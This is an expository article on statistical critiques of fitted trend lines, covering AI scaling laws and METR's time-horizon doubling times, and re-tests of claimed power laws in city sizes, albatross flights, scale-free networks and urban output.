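# Statistical critiques of AI trend lines, scaling-law fits and doubling times

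## Three kinds of trend line and how they are fitted

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often start from a fitted line. A researcher collects measurements, such as the prediction error of language models of different sizes or the length of the tasks that successive AI systems can complete, fits a line to them, and extends it to sizes or dates that nobody has measured. Developers have used such lines to decide how large a system to train, and people now cite them in public debate about how soon AI will do long, skilled tasks. Statistical critics dispute how the lines are fitted, how good the measurements are, and whether a good fit justifies a forecast. Much of this repeats an older argument in physics, biology and network science, where researchers reported one kind of straight line, the power law, in data that did not always support it.

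The disputed trend lines represent three different claims. They are easy to confuse because each looks like a straight line on a suitable chart.

### City sizes, loss and time horizons

In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman plotted how often each size occurs among some 2,700 US cities with at least 10,000 people. On logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, the points fell close to a straight line. This is the sign of a power-law distribution, in which the probability p(x) of finding a city of size x is proportional to x to the power −α. Newman estimated the exponent α at 2.30, so doubling the size divides the frequency by 2 to the power 2.30, or about five. For example, cities of around 400,000 people are about a fifth as common as cities of around 200,000, counted over a range of the same width. The pattern holds only above a certain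 size, which Newman put at 40,000 people. *The Gompertz-Zipf city size distribution and urban allometry* (2026) points out that different researchers put this threshold in different places.

A power-law relation between two measured quantities has the form y = c·x^b, where c and b are constants. Gravity, which weakens with the square of distance, is the textbook case. Newman treats such laws separately from distributions. The best-known example in AI is from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). They trained many language models and recorded each one's loss, meaning its average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). With a well-chosen model size and enough data, loss followed a power law in computing power with an exponent of −0.050, so ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by about 0.89. Machine-learning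 researchers call such a fit a scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of their data but noted that the curve must flatten before loss reaches zero. Later scaling laws add a constant for the irreducible loss that would remain at unlimited scale. One of these, the Chinchilla law of 2022, also has separate terms for model size and training data.

In an exponential trend over time, a quantity grows by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. The leading example comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. For the original version, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and assigned each a human completion time, usually by timing skilled people and otherwise by estimate.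 They ran each AI model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve giving the model's chance of success as a function of human completion time. The chart plots each model's time horizon, the human completion time at which its curve crosses 50%, against the model's release date.

A straight line through those points, with horizons on a logarithmic axis, gave a doubling time of 212 days. METR's result therefore comes from two fits, first a success curve for each model and then a trend line through the horizons. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, stress that release dates are not used in fitting the success curves. That stage does not force the horizons to grow exponentially.

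### Reading an exponent or a doubling time from a slope

*Zipf's Law for All the Natural Cities around the World* (2014) gives an example of ten invented cities with sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10. Size halves each time rank doubles, as it does from the first city to the second, the second to the fourth, and the fourth to the eighth. On ordinary axes, these points drop steeply and then level off. On log-log axes, where both scales are logarithmic, each doubling of rank is one step to the right and each halving of size is one step down, so the points lie on a straight line with slope −1. Size is proportional to rank to the power −1, and the slope of the line is that exponent.

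The same thing happens for any power-law relation. Taking logarithms of y = c·x^b gives

log y = log c + b·log x,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope b. A distribution works the same way, with slope −α for the frequency of each size. If a researcher plots the number of cities at least as large as x, the line is shallower, with slope −(α − 1).

An exponential trend is a straight line on semi-log axes, with dates on an ordinary horizontal axis and time horizons on a logarithmic vertical one. Suppose a time horizon is 10 minutes at the start, 20 minutes after six months, 40 after twelve and 80 after eighteen. The base-2 logarithms are 3.32, 4.32, 5.32 and 6.32, rising by one every six months. The slope is 1/6 of a doubling per month, and the doubling time is one divided by the slope, or six months. With natural logarithms, the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the slope. METR's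 doubling time of 212 days is equivalent to growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

The same four horizons would curve on log-log axes, and a power law curves on semi-log axes, so choosing the axes involves a guess about the shape of the curve.

### Fitting the line and measuring its uncertainty

Real data points rarely lie exactly on a line, so a researcher needs a rule for choosing one. Least squares takes the vertical distance from each point to the line, squares it, and picks the line with the smallest total. Because the distances are squared, a point two units from the line adds as much to the total as four points one unit away. Kwa and colleagues applied least squares to the logarithm of the time horizon, so that missing by a factor of two counts the same for a one-minute horizon as for a one-hour horizon. NIST's *Process Modeling*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute,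 lists the usual assumptions behind such fits, including that the random errors average zero, that they have the same spread everywhere along the line, and that the quantity on the horizontal axis contains no error.

Maximum likelihood starts from a description of how chance produced the data and picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. If a coin lands heads seven times in ten, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its chance of heads is 70%, which gives that result a probability of about 27%, compared with about 12% for a fair coin. METR's success curves are based on the same idea, and Nguyen and Fithian note that fitting them without weights is maximum likelihood with each AI attempt treated as an independent success or failure. The choice of fitting rule can greatly affect the result. Newman generated a million random numbers from a power-law distribution with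 a true exponent of 2.5. A least-squares line through the log-log histogram gave an exponent of 2.26, with a stated error of only 0.02, while maximum likelihood gave 2.500. The far end of such a histogram has few observations per bin and is very noisy, which violates the least-squares assumption of equal spread.

A confidence interval attaches a range to an estimate. For METR's doubling time of 212 days, the 95% interval ran from 171 to 249 days. The 95% describes the procedure that produced the interval, not the chance that the true value lies between those two numbers. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that if researchers computed such intervals repeatedly in valid applications, 95% of them on average would contain the true value. An application is valid only if every assumption in the calculation holds, including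 those about the form of the curve and how the researchers collected the data and selected the analysis.

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would change if the data were gathered again. *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) describes the basic method. The analyst draws n values at random from the n measurements, allowing repeats, so some measurements appear more than once and others drop out. The analyst then fits the new set, repeats the process perhaps a thousand times, and takes the spread of the answers as the uncertainty. Kwa and colleagues did 10,000 rounds, redrawing families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then individual AI attempts.

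The resulting ranges for single models can be wide. In a later METR note, one of the paper's main authors puts the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But a redraw that happens to contain hard tasks lowers every model's horizon together, so Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one horizon.

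Cross-validation tests a fit on data that the researcher kept out of the fitting. In the five-fold version, the researcher splits the data into five parts, fits the curve to four, scores its predictions on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. According to *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009), statisticians use it to estimate a fit's error on new data and to choose between rival fits. It detects curves so flexible that they follow the noise, because these do well on the data used to fit them and badly on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian use the five-fold version to compare ways of drawing METR's success curves. With a random split, though, the held-out part covers much the same range as the other four, so a good score supports the curve inside that range but is little evidence for its extension. To test the extension,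 researchers need to hold out the largest models or the latest dates, or wait for new data.

### Level and slope

Two lines can disagree in height or in steepness. The level of a line is its height at a given date, and the slope is how fast it rises. An error that multiplies every measurement by the same factor changes the level only, because on a logarithmic axis multiplication lifts all the points by the same distance. An error that grows along the line tilts it. The four invented horizons show both effects, in minutes:

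| Month | True horizon | Every value three times too high | Error grows by half at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| 6 | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| 12 | 40 | 120 | 90 |
| 18 | 80 | 240 | 270 |
| Doubling time | 6 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |

At month 18 the two faulty series are close, at 240 and 270 minutes, but their forecasts differ a good deal. The true line reaches 167 hours, about one month of full-time work, near month 60. The series with every value tripled reaches it at about month 50, and the series with the growing error at about month 38. For a more distant target, the tripled series would still be ten months early, while the series with the growing error would be early by more than it is here.

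Kwa and colleagues made the same comparison with real numbers, using a horizon of 39 minutes for OpenAI's model o1 and a doubling time of 218 days. These values put a one-month horizon about 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years later if the true doubling time were twice as long.

Measurement choices can change a trend line's level or its slope. METR combines several people's times on a task using the geometric mean, and its later note estimates that using the ordinary average would raise human times by about 25%. If that increase were the same for every task, it would raise every horizon by about a third of a doubling and leave the doubling time unchanged. The note also reports a concern from Tom Cunningham, a METR colleague, that most of the long tasks have estimated human times, so a consistent error in those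 estimates could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. The note predicts little effect on the long-run doubling time, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length.

### When the curve has the wrong shape

The interval around a slope shows how precisely the data determine the slope, assuming the trend is a straight line. It does not account for the chance that the trend has a different shape. Newman gives this warning about the exponents for cities and the other data sets, whose quoted errors cover only sampling. Clauset and colleagues make the same point about maximum likelihood, which returns the best-fitting power law even when the data do not follow one. They add that looking roughly straight on log-log axes is a necessary but not sufficient condition for a power law.

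A trend line can fit the existing data closely and still extrapolate badly, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model's loss can never fall below a floor of 2, and the part above the floor starts at 2 and halves with each tenfold increase in computing power. At 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power, the loss is then 4, 3 and 2.5. A researcher who leaves out the floor and fits a plain power law by least squares on the logarithms gets 3.93, 3.11 and 2.46, all within 4% of the true values. With ordinary measurement noise, errors this small would go unnoticed. At 1,000 units, the fitted line predicts a loss of 1.94, but the true loss is 2.25. At a million units, it predicts 0.96, well below the floor, but the true loss is 2.03.

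Kaplan and colleagues found that the best size for a language model grows as computing power to the power 0.73, whereas the Chinchilla study put the exponent near 0.50. For a hundredfold increase in computing power, the first exponent calls for a model 29 times larger and the second for a model ten times larger. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the gap to two features of the earlier work: it used small models, and it left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary. When those parameters are left out, the relation bends at small sizes and is not a power law. Pearce and Song generated artificial data from the Chinchilla formula over Kaplan's range, fitted a straight line, and obtained a slope of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. That slope described small models fairly well but was a poor guide to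 large ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, accordingly treats a scaling law as a local empirical description.

Extrapolation extends a fitted line beyond the range of its data, and a mistake about the line's shape matters more the further it is extended. *Let Time Tell* (2026), drawing on work by Shen and Meinshausen, measures this by how far apart two curves can be at a point beyond the observed range if they agree everywhere within it. If both must be straight lines, the gap is zero, because straight lines that agree over a range agree everywhere. If the only rule is a limit on steepness, the largest possible gap grows in proportion to the distance beyond the data. If the curves need only keep rising, the gap has no limit. The small uncertainty of an extended straight line therefore comes largely from the assumption that it stays straight.

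*Confronting Uncertainty in Mechanism-AI Coupled Dynamical Systems* (2026) fitted a statistical model to the first 86 days of case counts in a simulated epidemic and computed 95% prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain individual observations. The intervals contained the counts for 85 of those 86 days, but for only 10 of the next 14, as transmission turned upward. This is a single simulated run, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

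Kwa and colleagues acknowledged the same limit in their own forecast. They extended the 2019–2025 trend and got an 80% interval of late 2028 to early 2031 for the first AI with a one-month horizon. They said most of their uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and from how well the tasks represent real work, and the interval includes neither. In case growth had sped up, they also fitted a line to only the six models from 2024–2025. That forecast put half the probability in 2027 and early 2028, before the original interval begins.

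## Power-law distributions re-tested on the original data

For many years, the usual evidence for a power-law distribution was a plot that looked straight on log-log axes. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, recalls that network researchers relied on this test. Many of them had reason to hope for a power law. Power laws had played a key part in the physics of phase transitions since the 1960s, according to Quanta Magazine's *Scant Evidence of Power Laws Found in Real-World Networks* (2018). Physics World's *Pondering the power law* explains that enthusiasts thought that if earthquakes and measles outbreaks follow the same power law, something similar must drive both.

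In 2007, Clauset and colleagues published a procedure for testing whether data follow a power law and applied it to 24 data sets that other researchers had said did. Ecologists and network scientists soon ran similar re-tests, and some of the researchers whose claims were tested replied.

### Why a line through the histogram misleads

The traditional method, which goes back to Vilfredo Pareto's work on wealth in the 1890s, is to sort the observations into bins, plot the counts on log-log axes and fit a line by least squares. Newman had already shown with a million random numbers that this can give a wrong exponent, and the errors can be much larger with less data. Clauset and colleagues drew 10,000 numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. A line fitted to a histogram with equal bins gave 1.39, with a stated error of 0.05, so the true value was 22 standard errors away. Bins that widen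 toward larger values, a common remedy for noise in the tail, gave 1.19.

Empty bins explain part of the bias. Suppose a power law predicts 0.1 observations in each of ten bins far out in the tail. On average, about one of the ten will contain an observation. The empty bins drop off the plot because zero has no logarithm, and the remaining bin shows ten times the expected count. As a result, the tail looks too high and the fitted line is too shallow.

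The error bars are also wrong because the standard formula assumes that the noise around the line follows a bell curve, and the noise in the logarithm of a small count does not. Researchers can avoid bins by plotting the number of observations at least as large as each value, but neighbouring points on that plot share most of their observations, so they are far from independent. In the same test, this method gave a good estimate, 2.4869, but its stated standard error was only 0.0003, which put the estimate more than 40 standard errors from the true value.

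Researchers often defended such lines by quoting a high R², the share of the variation in the plotted points that the line accounts for. A high R² is weak evidence for a power law, as an invented example shows. In it, the base-10 logarithm of a frequency is 0, −1, −2.2, −3.6 and −5.2 at sizes of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. These points bend steadily downward, as they would for a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. A straight line through them still has an R² of 0.99, but at a size of one million it predicts a frequency about 25 times higher than the curve does. Shalizi (2007), in *So You Think You Have a Power Law*, a blog commentary on the joint paper, notes that many distributions give a very high R², so it cannot distinguish a power law from the alternatives. These objections concern fitting distributions. AI scaling laws relate two measured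 quantities, so they need to be examined separately.

### The procedure step by step

Suppose that a power law holds above some cutoff, x_min. The maximum-likelihood estimate of its exponent is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min),

where the x_i are the n observations at or above the cutoff. Take five invented cities with 60,000, 75,000, 100,000, 150,000 and 400,000 people, and a cutoff of 50,000. Their ratios to the cutoff are 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 8. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.18, 0.41, 0.69, 1.10 and 2.08, which add up to 4.46, and the estimate is 1 + 5/4.46 = 2.12. The standard error is roughly (α − 1)/√n, or 0.50 here. With 500 cities of the same kind it would be 0.05.

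The formula works because, under a power law, the logarithms of these ratios average 1/(α − 1), so the analyst can calculate α from that average without binning the data or fitting a line. A heavier tail has larger ratios and therefore a lower exponent.

The formula does not set the cutoff. A cutoff that is too low includes data that do not follow the power law, which distorts the exponent, while one that is too high discards good data and makes the estimate noisier. Clauset and colleagues estimate the exponent above each possible cutoff and keep the cutoff whose fit has the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from the data. This distance is the largest gap between the fraction of observations below any given size and the fraction the fit predicts. For the five cities it is 0.18, because the fit predicts that 18% of them are smaller than 60,000 and none are. In trials on artificial data,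 the method gave good results with about 1,000 or more observations above the true cutoff.

To test whether the best-fitting power law is plausible, the analyst generates many artificial data sets, about 2,500 for a result accurate to two decimal places. The analyst draws values above the cutoff from the fitted power law and resamples the real data for values below it, then fits each artificial set from scratch, with its own cutoff and exponent. Reusing the original cutoff and exponent would make the artificial sets look further from a power law than they are, so the real data would pass the test too easily.

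The p-value is the share of artificial data sets that lie further from their own fits than the real data lie from theirs. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. A high p-value therefore favours the power law, although researchers using other tests usually hope for a low one.

Passing the test is weak evidence of a power law when the sample is small. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 numbers at a time from a power law, a log-normal distribution and an exponential distribution, whose tail shrinks much faster. On average, samples of this size from all three passed the test. The p-values for the log-normal and exponential samples fell below 0.1 only with more data.

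For this reason the last step compares the power law with specific rivals. The analyst fits each rival by maximum likelihood to the same data above the cutoff, then subtracts its log-likelihood from the power law's, so a positive difference favours the power law. For the five cities, the log-likelihood is −28.45 under the power law and −28.36 under an exponential distribution. The exponential therefore makes the data about 9% more probable, which is too small a difference to choose between them. A test by the econometrician Quang Vuong compares the difference in log-likelihoods with the size of its likely chance fluctuations, and it can give the result "undecided". When Clauset and colleagues allowed that result, the test misclassified power-law and log-normal samples only a few times in a thousand, even for modest sample sizes.

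### The 24 data sets

Seven of the 24 data sets failed the fit test. In the comparison with rival distributions, a power law with an exponential cut-off fitted many of the data sets better than a pure power law did. The exponential cut-off is an extra factor that makes the very largest values much rarer. It is separate from the cutoff x_min, which marks where the tail begins.

| Support for a power law | Passed the fit test | Failed the fit test |
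|---|---|---|
| Good | Word frequencies in *Moby Dick* | |
| Moderate: rivals also plausible | Cities, wars, terrorist attacks, blackouts, book sales, religions, bird sightings, citations, papers per mathematician, protein interactions | |
| Only with an exponential cut-off | Solar flares, surnames, internet links, phone calls, email address books, species per genus | Earthquakes, forest fires, website hits, links to websites |
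| None | | Wealth of the richest Americans, sizes of web downloads, a bacterium's metabolic network |

A power law fit city sizes fairly well. Clauset and colleagues estimated a cutoff of about 52,000 people and an exponent of 2.37 ± 0.08, close to Newman's 40,000 and 2.30. The p-value was 0.76, which gave no reason to reject the power law. But only about 580 of the 19,447 places in the census data were above the cutoff, and a log-normal fit almost equally well, so the data are also consistent with log-normal city sizes.

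Ties of this kind were common. The comparison ruled out the log-normal only for web downloads, where the power law had also failed. Shalizi adds in his commentary that the log-normal usually fitted slightly better than the power law, though seldom significantly. The re-test also gave different values for some published exponents. For example, earlier researchers had reported 2.44 for the protein network, but Clauset and colleagues found 3.1 ± 0.3.

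Readers drew opposite conclusions from the table. Stumpf and Porter wrote in *Critical Truths About Power Laws* (*Science*, 2012) that most reported power laws lack statistical support, and cited this study for the statement that the "overwhelming majority" of the power laws it examined had failed testing. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Rah Power Laws*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He counted only three data sets with less than moderate support, and no specific rival fit significantly better in any of them. If this was the best criticism available, he wrote, it amounted to strong support for power laws.

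Hanson was right about the wording, since seven of the 24 data sets failed, or 29%. Adding the six that passed but fitted better with an exponential cut-off brings the total to 13, just over half. A critic could reach an overwhelming majority only by requiring a power law to beat every rival, a standard that only word frequencies met. But Hanson's count of three treats a power law with a cut-off as a power law. Shalizi replied that the cut-off removes the gigantic events that make power laws alarming. Hanson added this reply to the post and accepted that it eased the worst fears about disasters. The count of failures has no bearing on Stumpf and Porter's further complaint that researchers seldom know enough about the mechanism for a power law to be useful.

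### Albatrosses, deer and bumblebees

The most famous power-law claim in ecology concerned the wandering albatross. In 1992, researchers attached loggers to five birds on Bird Island, South Georgia, to record how much of each hour they spent sitting on the sea. The researchers counted each run of dry hours as a flight. A log-log histogram of the 363 flights from 19 trips showed a straight line, with an exponent of about 2. In 1996 they concluded that albatrosses search for food by Lévy flight, a random walk whose step lengths have a power-law tail with an exponent between 1 and 3. Making many short moves and a few very long ones would be an efficient way to find scattered prey. A follow-up study reported the same pattern in deer and bumblebees, and other studies later reported similar patterns in grey seals and spider monkeys.

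Edwards, Phillips and colleagues (2007) went back to the raw records in *Revisiting Lévy flight search patterns of wandering albatrosses, bumblebees and deer*. Gandhimohan Viswanathan, who was first author on the original albatross study, was among them. For six of the trips, a satellite transmitter had shown when the bird left the island. In one of these, the logger's first "flight" lasted 46 hours, but the bird had spent the first 41 ashore. In another, a 67-hour flight shrank to less than one hour. Time on the nest had produced the longest flights, on which the power-law claim depended. After the correction, the longest flight fell from 99 hours to 20, and the points on the log-log plot followed a curve.

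Edwards and colleagues also had new data on 1,416 flights by 20 birds in 2004, timed to within ten seconds. The longest flight lasted 14.9 hours. The flights fitted a gamma distribution, whose tail decays exponentially, as expected if birds on long flights met prey at random with a constant low probability.

For the deer and bumblebees, Edwards and colleagues compared a power law with an exponential distribution using Akaike weights, which turn the likelihoods of competing statistical models into shares of support that add up to one. With both distributions limited to the ranges assumed in the earlier study, the exponential had a weight of 0.9994 for one group of deer and 0.95 for the other. For bees with plenty of food, the weights favoured neither distribution. For bees with little food, they leaned toward the power law, but this preference disappeared when the researchers slightly relaxed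 the assumed maximum distance. A more basic problem was that neither dataset measured a search path. The deer data recorded time spent eating at a feeding site, and the bee data recorded distances between flower heads.

The re-test did not end the debate about albatrosses. *Lévy patterns in seabirds are multifaceted* (2016) cites later studies as strong evidence that albatrosses do perform Lévy flights, with power-law flight times where food is scarce. *Incorrect Likelihood Methods Were Used to Infer Scaling Laws of Marine Predator Search Behaviour* (2012) disputed the methods of a study that had found a close match to an exponent of 2 in five species. The later evidence does not validate the 1992 analysis, because the longest flights in its data never took place. A different fitting method could not have revealed this without the satellite data.

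### Nearly a thousand networks

Network scientists had made the broadest claim. They call a network scale-free if the degrees of its nodes (the number of links each node has) follow a power law. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported this pattern in three networks and proposed that it arises through preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. Over the next two decades, researchers described a great many networks as scale-free. The label has practical consequences because, in theory, an epidemic can spread widely through an infinitely large scale-free network with an exponent below 3, however weakly the disease transmits.

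Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 928 networks from biology, technology, transport, social life and information systems. Some networks have several lists of degrees. A citation network, for example, is directed, so it has one list for incoming links, one for outgoing links and one for the total. Broido and Clauset therefore split each network into simple graphs with one list each, discarded graphs that were too dense or too sparse, and ran the 2007 procedure on the remaining 3,662. Researchers had used "scale-free" in several senses, so they sorted the networks into increasingly strict categories. Fungal and slime-mould networks, which grow across a surface and were unlikely to be scale-free, made up 28% of the collection, so they also reported the share of networks in each category with these excluded.

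| Category | Requirement | All networks | Without fungal networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-Weak | No rival beats the power law in at least half of the graphs | 46% | 65% |
| Weakest | The fit test does not reject a power law in at least half of the graphs | 29% | 40% |
| Weak | As Weakest, with at least 50 nodes in the tail | 19% | 27% |
| Strong | As Weak and Super-Weak, with an exponent between 2 and 3 in at least half of the graphs | 10% | 13% |
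| Strongest | Strong in at least 90% of the graphs, and no rival better in at least 95% | 4% | 5% |

The remaining 49% met neither the Super-Weak nor the Weakest standard. All the fungal networks are in that group, so leaving them out would reduce its share to roughly 29%. The share of failures thus depends heavily on which networks are in the collection, but the shares in the strict categories hardly change.

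The log-normal fitted better than the power law in 48% of networks and worse in 12%, and the comparison was inconclusive in the rest. Results also varied by field, with 28% of technological networks but no social networks reaching the Strong category.

A preprint with nearly the same results had appeared in January 2018, and Barabási (2018) answered it that March in *Love is All You Need*. Part of the reply was that theorists knew by 2001 that real networks should depart from a pure power law. Links between existing nodes flatten the curve at small degrees, ageing or removal of nodes cuts it off at large ones, and differences in the nodes' ability to attract links bend it in other ways. Barabási compared fitting a pure power law to every network to dropping a feather and concluding that Newton was wrong about gravity. The preprint had found that a power law with an exponential cut-off beat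 the pure form in 51% of networks, and Barabási counted this as a success for the theory.

The published procedure allows for some of this. It ignores small degrees, so flattening there does little harm. Broido and Clauset also repeated the analysis with the cut-off form left out of the rival distributions and got similar results. Barabási proposes building a theory of how each network grew and testing the distribution it predicts. That would be a stronger test, but few networks have such a theory. Without such a prediction, a theory that allows cut-offs, stretched exponentials and logarithmic corrections can accommodate almost any heavy-tailed result.

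Barabási also criticized the categories, arguing that the 50% and 90% requirements are arbitrary and give graphs that don't matter the same weight as those that do. In a citation network, for example, the number of citations a paper receives may follow a power law, but there is no reason to expect the same of the number of references it contains, which depends partly on journal policy. His best evidence came from the preprint's own appendix. Only 62% of artificial networks grown by preferential attachment reached the Weakest category, and none reached the Strongest. Purely random networks are not scale-free, yet 51% of them reached the Weakest category.

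The criticism of the method was fair, because a procedure that rates known scale-free networks so low may also miss real-world ones. The figure for random networks also shows that qualifying for the Weakest category means little. The published version includes a permissive check, which counts a network if any one of its graphs qualifies. Under that rule, artificial directed networks grown by preferential attachment do reach the top category, and the share of real networks there rises from 4% to 18%. So the voting rule accounts for some of the rarity, but more than four in five real networks still miss the top category.

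Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) changed the definition in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*. They required only that the fraction of nodes with degree above k equal k to the power −(α − 1) multiplied by a slowly varying function. Such a function, for example a constant or a logarithm, barely changes in proportion when a large k doubles. The distribution can take any shape at small and medium degrees, as long as it approaches a power law in the far tail. Statisticians in finance and insurance often use this definition.

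They estimated the tail with three methods from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They classified a network as power-law if all three estimates of the exponent were below 5. Among 115 networks with more than 1,000 nodes, 49% of the undirected ones qualified. Of the directed networks, 24% qualified on both incoming and outgoing links, and 82% on at least one. They concluded that scale-free networks are not rare.

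The two surveys contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Voitalov and colleagues count exponents up to 5, a limit they acknowledge is arbitrary, whereas the Strong category in the other survey stops at 3. They also acknowledge that no statistical test can reject their looser definition. At any sample size, some distributions that meet it produce data that look nothing like a power law, and some that don't meet it produce data that look just like one. Agreement among the three estimators is the best available evidence, but it is weaker than a passed test.

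Holme saw two camps behind the dispute. One calls a network scale-free if its degrees would approach a power law as it kept growing by the same mechanism, so a failed test on today's finite network hardly matters. The other wants to describe the finite network itself. Holme suggested keeping both meanings, calling the first "emergent" and the second "statistical". To test the emergent kind properly, researchers would have to infer how a network grows and project that growth to infinity, which is impossible where nobody recorded the growth. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) used an indirect test. It took smaller random samples of nodes from each network and found that, for many networks, the degree distribution changed with sample size as a scale-free network's should.

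### What later work has settled

*On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis*, a mathematical study by Drees and colleagues (2018), examined the 2007 procedure's rule for choosing the cutoff, x_min. According to *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026), a review of such rules, the study found that this rule tends to set the cutoff too high and gives less accurate exponents than a better choice would. A high cutoff leaves fewer observations in the tail, which makes the test less likely to reject a power law. The test therefore probably failed to reject some false power laws.

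The fit test can reject a true power law when observations depend on one another. Its artificial data sets consist of independent draws, but real observations often come in clusters, as earthquakes do with their aftershocks, and clustered data stray further from their long-run distribution by chance. Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, describes a time series that is constructed to follow a power law exactly but that the standard test would still reject. Altmann argues that a rejection, including those by Stumpf and Porter and by Broido and Clauset, applies to the power law and independence together. Gerlach and Altmann (2019), in *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, propose calculating how much correlation an analyst can assume and still reject the law. They add that most comparisons with rival distributions also ignore dependence. The 2007 rejection of a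 power law for the earthquake data is therefore less conclusive than its p-value of 0.00 suggests.

The opposing camps now largely agree on estimation. Both have stopped fitting a line to a histogram, and they often compute exponents in the same way, since the Hill estimator, one of the three methods that Voitalov and colleagues used, is the formula that Clauset and colleagues recommend. They still disagree about how to choose the tail and how pure a power law has to be. The second is a question of definition, which more data on the same networks will not settle.

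For many purposes, it may not matter whether a distribution is exactly a power law. Holme believes that most network scientists now care more about whether it has a heavy tail. In *Power laws and all that jazz*, Clauset (2007) asked whether a system would behave differently if its tail were log-normal, and noted that researchers rarely check. The exact shape does matter for extrapolation, and Clauset and colleagues give the example of predicting how often major earthquakes and meteor impacts will happen.

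## Power-law relations between two quantities, from cities to language models

Some objections to power-law distributions do not apply to AI scaling laws, because scaling laws relate two measured quantities rather than describe how often models of each size occur.

Fitting a power law between two quantities avoids the bias from histograms, because each point already has two measured values, such as a trained model's size and its loss, and needs no binning. Least squares on the logarithms is then a reasonable method. Shalizi (2011), in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, notes that its estimate approaches the right exponent as data accumulate, even if the noise is not Gaussian, although the stated standard errors are unreliable in that case.

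A relation between two quantities also doesn't need the tail cutoff, x_min. A power-law distribution needs one because its total probability would be infinite if the formula continued down to size zero. Researchers fitting a relation still have to decide which sizes the law covers, though, and that choice can change the exponent.

Three objections still apply in full: other curves may fit as well as the power law, the data may cover too narrow a range to tell them apart, and a high R² is weak evidence for a power law.

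### City output and population

In 2007, Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues reported that the economic output of US cities grows as a power of population, with an exponent above 1. Shalizi reanalysed the 2006 figures for 366 metropolitan areas and got a similar result, an exponent of 1.12 (95% interval 1.10 to 1.15) with an R² of 0.96. With this exponent, a city twice as large produces about 9% more per person.

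If total output grows as population to the power 1.12, output per head must grow as population to the power 0.12. The two statements are equivalent, but the fit for output per head has a much lower R², at 0.24. Shalizi also tried three other curves for output per head. A logarithmic curve adds the same number of dollars with each doubling of population, a logistic curve eventually levels off, and a spline is a flexible curve whose shape comes from the data. Their R² values were 0.23, 0.26 and 0.29. All four curves had typical errors of 25% or 26%, compared with 30% for predicting the same output per head everywhere.

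Five invented cities show why the totals look so much better:

| Population | Output per head | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $30,000 | $1.5 billion |
| 200,000 | $60,000 | $12 billion |
| 800,000 | $40,000 | $32 billion |
| 3.2 million | $60,000 | $192 billion |
| 12.8 million | $30,000 | $384 billion |

On log-log axes, the best-fit line for output per head against population is flat, with an R² of 0. The best-fit line for total output against population has a slope of 1 and an R² of 0.98. Total output is population times output per head, so population appears on both axes. Population varies by a factor of 256 across these cities and output per head only by a factor of two, so population accounts for nearly all the variation in total output. If each city were only 25% larger than the one before, with the same outputs per head, the R² for total output would drop to 0.51.

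Shalizi calculated that R² for the real cities would be 0.94 even if output per head were independent of size, barely below the observed 0.96. Shalizi then generated artificial outputs from the logistic curve and fitted a power law to the totals. The median exponent was 1.12 and the median R² was 0.96, the same as for the real data.

The narrow range of the data makes the rival curves hard to tell apart. Output per head in the richest metropolitan area was only 5.2 times that in the poorest. The 2007 study also claimed a power law for walking speed, using measurements from 15 cities, towns and villages where average speeds ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 metres per second. The researchers who collected those data in the 1970s had drawn a logarithmic curve through them. The two curves almost coincide over so small a range.

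None of this rules out a real advantage for large cities. In *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016) fitted 15 data sets with five statistical models that make different assumptions about how cities scatter around the trend. For US output, the exponent stayed between 1.11 and 1.14. For the output of Brazilian municipalities, it ranged from 1.04 to 2.00. The US trend is therefore fairly secure, but its exact shape is not, and elsewhere even the exponent can depend on assumptions about the scatter.

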